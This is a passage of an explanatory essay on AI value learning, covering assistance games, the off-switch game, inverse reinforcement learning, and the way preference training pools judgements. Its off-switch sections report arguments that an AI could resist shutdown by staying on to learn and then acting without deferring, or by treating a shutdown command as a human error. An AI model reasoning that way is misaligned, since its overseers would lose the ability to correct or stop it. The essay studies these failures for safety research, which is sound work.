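She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains about 4.1 on the robot's. The same choice leaves her better off for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. People therefore have a reason to do less than their best when an observer assumes that they always act as well as they can.

The team also ran a simulation in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then has to make its own way to the rewards. The "expert" human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. The "teaching" human visited both good areas. With 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. The teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learns, so the result is much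 better evidence of how people should teach such a robot than of how they would. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a cooking game in which the human's best move is sometimes to wait, even though this wastes a turn, because picking an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

Games in which two players know different things are usually extremely hard to solve. This game is easier because θ is the only information the players don't share, so the best policies need to track only the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ. The calculation assumes that somebody can program both players to follow an agreed plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible.

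Freeman's explanations of behaviour already included what people expect of the AI, as with the request for an apple. His AI could therefore recognise that someone was trying to teach it, if that was the simplest explanation of their odd behaviour. But his AI only tried to explain people's behaviour, and he had no theory of how people should behave to help it learn quickly. An assistance game provides such a theory, but it has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of humans with competing objectives as an interesting extension, and Freeman's proposal dealt with such a group from the start.

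The assumption that the human knows θ is a strong one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) recalls a distinction that the philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts drew in 1936 between people who know what is right but fail to do it and people who don't know how to reconcile their values and need to reflect. A smoker who can't quit might have the first problem. Someone torn between a career and a sick parent has the second, and a robot can't learn θ from them because they haven't worked it out yet.

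### The off switch

Assistance games attracted attention in AI safety largely because of an argument about shutting machines down. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the AI's uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

The robot in their game is considering an act. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

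- Going ahead scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off scores 0.
- Deferring scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the act whenever it is harmful.

Deferring is worth 4 more than the next best option. If the human stops the robot, the robot loses nothing by its own objective, because the act would have been bad for the human.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

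| Probability that the act is good | Go ahead | Switch off | Defer | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain the act is good is indifferent between deferring and going ahead if the human never errs, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability q, whether the act is good or bad. In the first example, deferring now scores 10q − 4, which beats going ahead only if q is above 0.6. In general, a robot that is more than 50% sure the act is good will defer only if the human is more likely to be right than the act is to be good. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only if the human is right more than 99% of the time.

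Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. They don't think deferring is always good. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants accepts correction more readily but is less useful. This loss grows with the number of possible actions.

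Freeman's AI is also uncertain about people's utilities, so it would also treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence about them. But that evidence would mostly concern that one person's utility. Suppose an act gives 1 unit each to a thousand people and takes 50 from the person at the switch. Even with a respect coefficient of 10, the act scores 1,000 − 10 × 50 = +500, so the AI would have a reason to continue despite knowing that this person objects.

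### After the robot has learned

The best-known objection to the off-switch argument comes from Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that if people's behaviour reveals what they want, the AI has a better option than being switched off. It can stay on, learn all it can from watching them, and then act on what it has learned without deferring to anyone. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

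*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that has three theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, so it rules out blue. Suppose the right product scores 10 and the wrong one 0. Guessing between the other two scores 5 on average, and making half of each also scores 5. Letting the humans take over might score 7, if they would do the right thing themselves but less efficiently. Of these options, the AI should accept being switched off. But it scores close to 10 if it resists, finds out which product is right and then makes it. All three theories may also be wrong, since the programmers may not want the universe full of paperclips or staples of any colour.

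Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged an important limitation of their game, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They said that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example with +10 and −10, a robot that could do this without any penalty would score 6, the same as if it deferred.

An AI that can't learn anything about the right utility function from people's behaviour has no reason to defer to them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI will average over it and behave as though it had a fixed goal.

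*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the robot's list of possibilities includes the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In an invented example, an act is really worth −10, but the programmers left out harmful outcomes, so the robot thinks the act is worth either +10 (probability 0.6) or +2 (probability 0.4). Going ahead has an expected value of 6.8, while deferring to a human who wrongly stops good acts 5% of the time has an expected value of 6.46, so the robot prefers to go ahead. If the human presses the switch because the act is harmful, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works, so that safety doesn't depend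 on an entire prior being right.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a 2022 exchange in which Russell answered Yudkowsky's deference objection. Russell replied that the AI would let itself be switched off, because it starts from a weak prior over utility functions and converges only gradually. He also answered the complaint that programmers who can't write down human values will have just as much trouble writing down a rule for learning them. He compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can do in their head, and said that writing an algorithm for it and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human preferences. But he said that if the rule is wrong, its being about humans doesn't help, because the AI will still do what it has learned to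 do and won't let anyone stop it.

I̶t seems that each of them is right about a different question.

As Russell says, a learning rule is easier to get right than a complete list of human values. But the argument for deference fails when the rule is wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. A broad prior makes this failure less likely because it is less likely to exclude the truth, but the robot cannot check for possibilities missing from its prior.

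*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about shutdown, proving a negative result for agents that maximise expected reward under a fixed reward function. In its setup, the reward for shutdown is 0 forever, while a flaw in the reward function makes the reward slightly higher than 0 in states that humans consider catastrophic. Such an agent would continue through a catastrophe rather than shut down. It is uncertain about the state of the world but not about its reward function, so the result doesn't refute assistance games. It does show why it matters that the robot is uncertain about its reward function in the right places.

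### From staples to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible reward functions. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in *AssistanceZero* (2025), built one in the video game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any program to go through one by one. A human wants to build a particular structure out of blocks, and the assistant has to help without knowing the design. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and plans ahead with a search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go.

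The team tested the assistant on structures it had not seen in training, with a simulated human that imitated real players. Together the two completed about 80% of the goal. The assistant contributed about 27%, and the human took about 158 actions. The assistant was more effective than one the team had trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a separate study with real people, it reduced the number of actions they needed.

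This is good evidence that assistance games can work with more than a handful of goals. It is weaker evidence about human values in general, because the only things a person can want in this game are arrangements of blocks. Freeman's prior covers any goal a program can express, which is one reason nobody could run his algorithm.

Developers of language models usually learn from people more directly. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score each answer. The training typically uses the same kind of formula that Ramachandran and Amir used for actions, under which people usually but not always prefer the answer with the higher score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

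Freeman's AI would watch what people do in their own lives and infer a separate utility function for each of them. Preference training collects people's opinions of the machine's answers and usually pools them into one score. It has no separate model of what the judges believe, so if they prefer an answer because they missed an error in it, the reward model learns to favour the error, much as a naive observer would conclude that Fred wanted box A. A standard reward model also gives a single score instead of a range of possibilities, so it lacks the uncertainty that the off-switch argument depends on.

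### Who cited Freeman

Freeman's clearest trace in the later literature is in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey. They cite his paper, which they date to 2009, and also list his 2008 essay on comparative advantage in their references. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so at least one person there knew Freeman's proposal. But the survey doesn't show that Freeman influenced Dewey, because it describes Hibbard as building on Dewey's work and Dewey's proposal only as similar to Freeman's. *Value learning* credits Dewey with suggesting value learning in 2011, four years after Freeman published a scheme that fits the description.

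The two 2016 papers on assistance games cite neither Freeman nor Dewey. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Russell's 1998 text, Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Ramachandran and Amir. It also cites a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and colleagues for the idea of a machine that helps someone whose goal is unknown to it. The authors may have heard of Freeman without citing him, but Russell and Abbeel had both worked on IRL before 2007 and could have developed assistance games from that work without help from SL4.

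## Limits on inferring and combining values, 2017 to 2026

Freeman proposed that an AI infer what people want from what they do by favouring simple explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that favouring simplicity isn't enough to do this, however much behaviour the AI observes.

They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, biases and all. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the office worker who always eats in the park has at least two explanations:

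- The park is worth 1 and the canteen 0, and the worker picks the option with the highest reward.
- The park is worth −1 and the canteen 0, and the worker picks the option with the lowest reward.

Reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves every choice unchanged, including choices that the worker has never faced. Opening a café therefore wouldn't help to tell these two explanations apart, though it could help to distinguish a worker who loves the park from one who loathes the canteen. But an AI that accepts the reversed explanation and tries to maximise the worker's reward will book the canteen.

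Every reward function fits a trip to the park, since a planner can ignore the rewards and go there regardless. If the AI knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its shortfall under at least one of these reward functions will be at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

### Simplicity and the speed prior

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program. This does little against the reversed explanation, which costs only a couple of minus signs. Three other explanations are about as short as any can be:

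- The worker ignores rewards, and all rewards are zero.
- The worker takes the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever the worker actually does and 0 for everything else.
- The worker takes the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever the worker actually does and 0 for everything else.

Each of these explanations is little more than a description of the worker's behaviour. Any explanation that fits has to contain that description in some form, so none can be much shorter than these.

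The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation of their behavior would have to include the size of the effect for each good. Armstrong and Mindermann call the greater length a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of the true explanation. Their evidence for it is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

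Freeman's speed prior also penalises slow programs, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketched a proof that the problem remains under measures of complexity that include running time. The zero-reward explanation runs about as fast as a program that only predicts the behaviour. The other two would be slower if the planner checked every possible action to see whether the worker would take it, but they can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and skip those checks.

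The damage depends on how much the explanations differ in length. Suppose each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and the reversed explanation is three bits longer than the true one. The reversed explanation is then an eighth as probable, so an AI that averaged the two would value the park at 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9 and still book it. But if the true explanation is 100 bits longer than the three short ones, it is about 10⁻³⁰ times as probable as each of them, and the short ones determine what the AI does. Under one of them the AI has no guidance, under another everything people do is good, and under the third everything they do is bad.

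Freeman had a partial defence. He assumed that people pursue what they want, with some mistakes, and this rules out a worker who seeks the lowest reward. But that assumption doesn't come from the speed prior or from anything the AI observes. It also doesn't rule out the second short explanation, in which nobody ever makes a mistake and a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants every cigarette.

### Beliefs and other people

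Freeman's AI also infers beliefs, which helps when somebody like Fred asks for the wrong box but gives the AI another way to infer the opposite of what a person wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. Her call is rational in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites.

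Economists who infer beliefs from bets have a similar problem, because people may bet on what they expect or on the outcome in which they most need the money. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) proposes asking about a related matter, chosen so that the answer makes no further difference to the person's interests and they have no reason to bet on anything except their beliefs. This requires a designed experiment, whereas Freeman's AI mostly watches people.

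Armstrong and Mindermann analysed only one person, while Freeman's explanations cover everybody at once. Covering everybody helps a little if people share one planner, because the program describes that planner once and would need extra code to make Ben seek low rewards while Ann seeks high ones. But reversing everybody together takes the same few symbols for eight billion people as for one. The AI would therefore probably either get the direction of everyone's values right or reverse them all.

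### When the assumed planner is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids most of this by assuming a particular planner, which may be the wrong one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the standard assumptions IRL can tolerate when the observer has unlimited data.

If the observer assumes that people choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Ramachandran and Amir's formula, under which people are more likely to choose better actions, tolerates more error. The observer still finds a reward with the right best policies as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. A smoker who wants to quit but gives in to most cravings does not meet this condition. If the observer must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, it can be wrong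 only about α, the person's competence.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the observer is wrong about how the person discounts the future. Suppose the worker's rewards are 10 for the park and 4 for the canteen, with a discount factor of 0.8, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer can't rule out a reward function that also subtracts 1,000 for leaving the canteen and adds 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for arriving there. Moving from the canteen to the park then reduces the total reward by 1,000. Staying in the canteen reduces it by a net 100 a day, which at a discount factor of 0.9 adds up to 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the extra terms don't affect the observer's comparison between moving and staying.

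At the worker's real discount factor, staying reduces the total discounted reward by only 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500. The canteen now has a false advantage of 500, which far exceeds the worker's real preference of 30 for a lifetime of park lunches. An AI using this reward function with the correct discount factor would therefore keep the worker in the canteen.

A prior that favours small rewards would make this particular mistake unlikely. Skalse and Abate also expect small errors in the discount factor to do less harm, since their theorem requires exactly the right policies. But the result is still a concern because, as they point out, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

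People also learn while the observer watches them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who knows only that a learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. Such an observer can do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, but it can't reliably infer how much better that action is than the others. With stronger assumptions, including that the learner's choices settle into Ramachandran and Amir's formula with a known α, it can infer those differences too. Freeman's AI would need them to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

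### Ways to narrow the candidates

Armstrong and Mindermann saw no reason for despair, because people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that an AI could use too. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), for example, subjects had to explain why somebody had gone to a particular place to eat. They favoured explanations based on preferences and false beliefs over those based on inconsistency over time.

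One approach limits the kinds of mistake the AI considers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with errors such as lapses, repeating earlier actions and planning only one step ahead. Seeking the lowest reward isn't on the list, which rules out the reversed explanation, but an error missing from the list can be mistaken for a preference.

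*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. If people earn points for getting out of a maze, their wrong turns show how they plan, and the AI can use this to infer what they want in tasks where it doesn't know the rewards. That should work well for other mazes, but it is less clear that people make the same mistakes when they choose a career.

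An AI could also examine the person's brain. If Alice's decision depends on a calculation based on the cards, she probably wants the money, and if it depends on Bob's manner, she probably wants him to win. But somebody would first have to work out which signals in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. This resembles Freeman's use of the speed prior, but it would penalise explanations that require the person to do a lot of thinking, rather than those that take the AI a long time to run. The assumption also excludes a planner that seeks the lowest reward, since that is a poor use of any amount of thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply.

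Rough assumptions are already good enough for some purposes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how Google researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But travellers have fairly obvious aims, and the researchers could check their predictions against more trips. Nobody has a similar way to check predictions about what people would want from an AI that can do almost anything.

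### Adding people up by accident

Developers of language models often combine people's wants without choosing a rule, because they train one reward model on everybody's judgements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

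Suppose five colleagues are choosing one place for a team lunch:

| | Three colleagues | Two colleagues | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1st | 3rd | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 |
| Canteen | 2nd | 1st | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| Café | 3rd | 2nd | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

The canteen wins, even though a majority prefers the park to each of the other places. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failings that preference training inherits from Borda count. If the café closed, the park would win by three votes to two, so the café affects the outcome even though it is nobody's first choice. The three colleagues could also get the park by pretending to like the canteen least, which would give the park 6 points, the café 5 and the canteen 4. People who rate a language model's answers have the same incentive to lie.

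Freeman would add up utilities on a fixed scale, such as one where everyone gives their first choice 1 and their last choice 0. If the three colleagues value the canteen at 0.1, the park wins by 3 to 2.3. If they value it at 0.9, the canteen wins by 4.7 to 3. The rankings are identical in both cases, so Borda count can't distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Pooled comparisons do give the correct order if people's differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every option.

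They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80 students each lose 0.01 in utility from seeing the information and 20 each gain 0.5, including it adds 9.2 in total, but Borda count leaves it out.

Borda count also uses a bounded scale, scoring each option by the share of other options that a person ranks below it. This spaces each person's options evenly from top to bottom. Freeman's scale allows uneven gaps, which protects the low-income students but also led his AI to kill Alice when there was no cookie. If the only options were killing her and leaving her alive, Borda count would give Alice and Bob one vote each, and the resulting tie would not guarantee her survival.

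People can also gain by exaggerating on Freeman's scale. Colleagues who value the canteen at 0.9 can get the park by claiming to value the canteen at 0. But his AI would infer their utilities from what they do, so they would have to behave as if the canteen were worthless to them, perhaps by going hungry whenever it rained.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores. In their training data, some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One of the new models preferred it 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% when it used scores near the bottom of each range. It judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, against 68% for the standard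 model. The ranges reveal disagreement, but a designer still has to decide how cautious the AI should be about it.

### Harm and its baseline

Freeman's respect coefficient also has a more recent counterpart. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half the people who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive with either treatment, but doctors prefer the first because the second kills some people who would have recovered without it.

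To capture this, they compare each possible outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. Any improvement is a benefit and any loss is a harm. The score of an act, relative to the default, is

benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

where λ is the AI's aversion to harm. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the scores are:

| | Benefit | Harm | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 9 |
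|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Setting λ to 9 is the same as giving Freeman's AI a compassion coefficient of 1 and a respect coefficient of 10. At that ratio, if treatment 2 were the only one available, the AI would withhold it and let 30 more out of every 100 people die. Doctors may well want some aversion to harm, but probably not that much.

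The arithmetic matches Freeman's, but he wanted to stop the AI from robbing one person to help another, whereas Richens and colleagues consider a single person who might end up better or worse off. Their formula therefore neither requires nor provides a way to compare utilities between people.

They define a loss more precisely. If Freeman's AI looked only at a patient's average prospects, both treatments would count as gains of 0.3 and the respect coefficient would never apply. The AI has to work out who would have recovered without treatment, which it can't do from survival statistics alone. Freeman's explanations are programs that model the world, so his AI could in principle rerun one with the same patient and a different action.

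Rewarding good outcomes can't replace this comparison. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pursuing any objective based only on what actually happens can cause needless harm after some change in circumstances, even if the AI retrains. The theorem doesn't show that such changes are common. Avoiding harm can require giving up little benefit. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose with 2% less effect on symptoms than the most effective one caused 90% less expected harm.

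Freeman seems to have measured losses against the AI doing nothing. Richens and colleagues let the designer choose the default, which could be a placebo or the usual standard of care. That would protect the person who needs weekly insulin. But stopping an assault would still count as harming the attacker if the default is to let the assault happen.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the whole project has the wrong aim. Their example is somebody who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. Freeman's AI would have to give each option a whole number, so it would either rank them or treat them as equal, even though the person can't do either.

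They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which fits a 2011 suggestion to Freeman that wants may form only in response to a situation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that judging an AI only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express can't distinguish respecting people from shaping what they come to want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected have a say in setting those standards. Many AI systems would fill different roles, instead of one system acting on the combined preferences of humanity.

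Freeman asked how anyone could work out what people want without turning it into a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by proposing ranges of utility or several separate scores, so that the AI can recognise when a person has no settled preference. They accept that utility functions are useful as compact approximations, since a long list of comparisons gives little guidance about new choices.

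The best reply to them is that an AI with a role still has to infer what people want. They themselves say that being helpful involves estimating the other person's goals, and a reversed reward or a wrong discount factor would spoil that estimate as easily as Freeman's. People who disagree about the standards also need a way to choose one, and a Borda count would have the same flaws as before.

Roles do limit the damage, though. An assistant that has misjudged somebody's goals can still have a rule against killing people, which an AI that only adds up utilities lacks.
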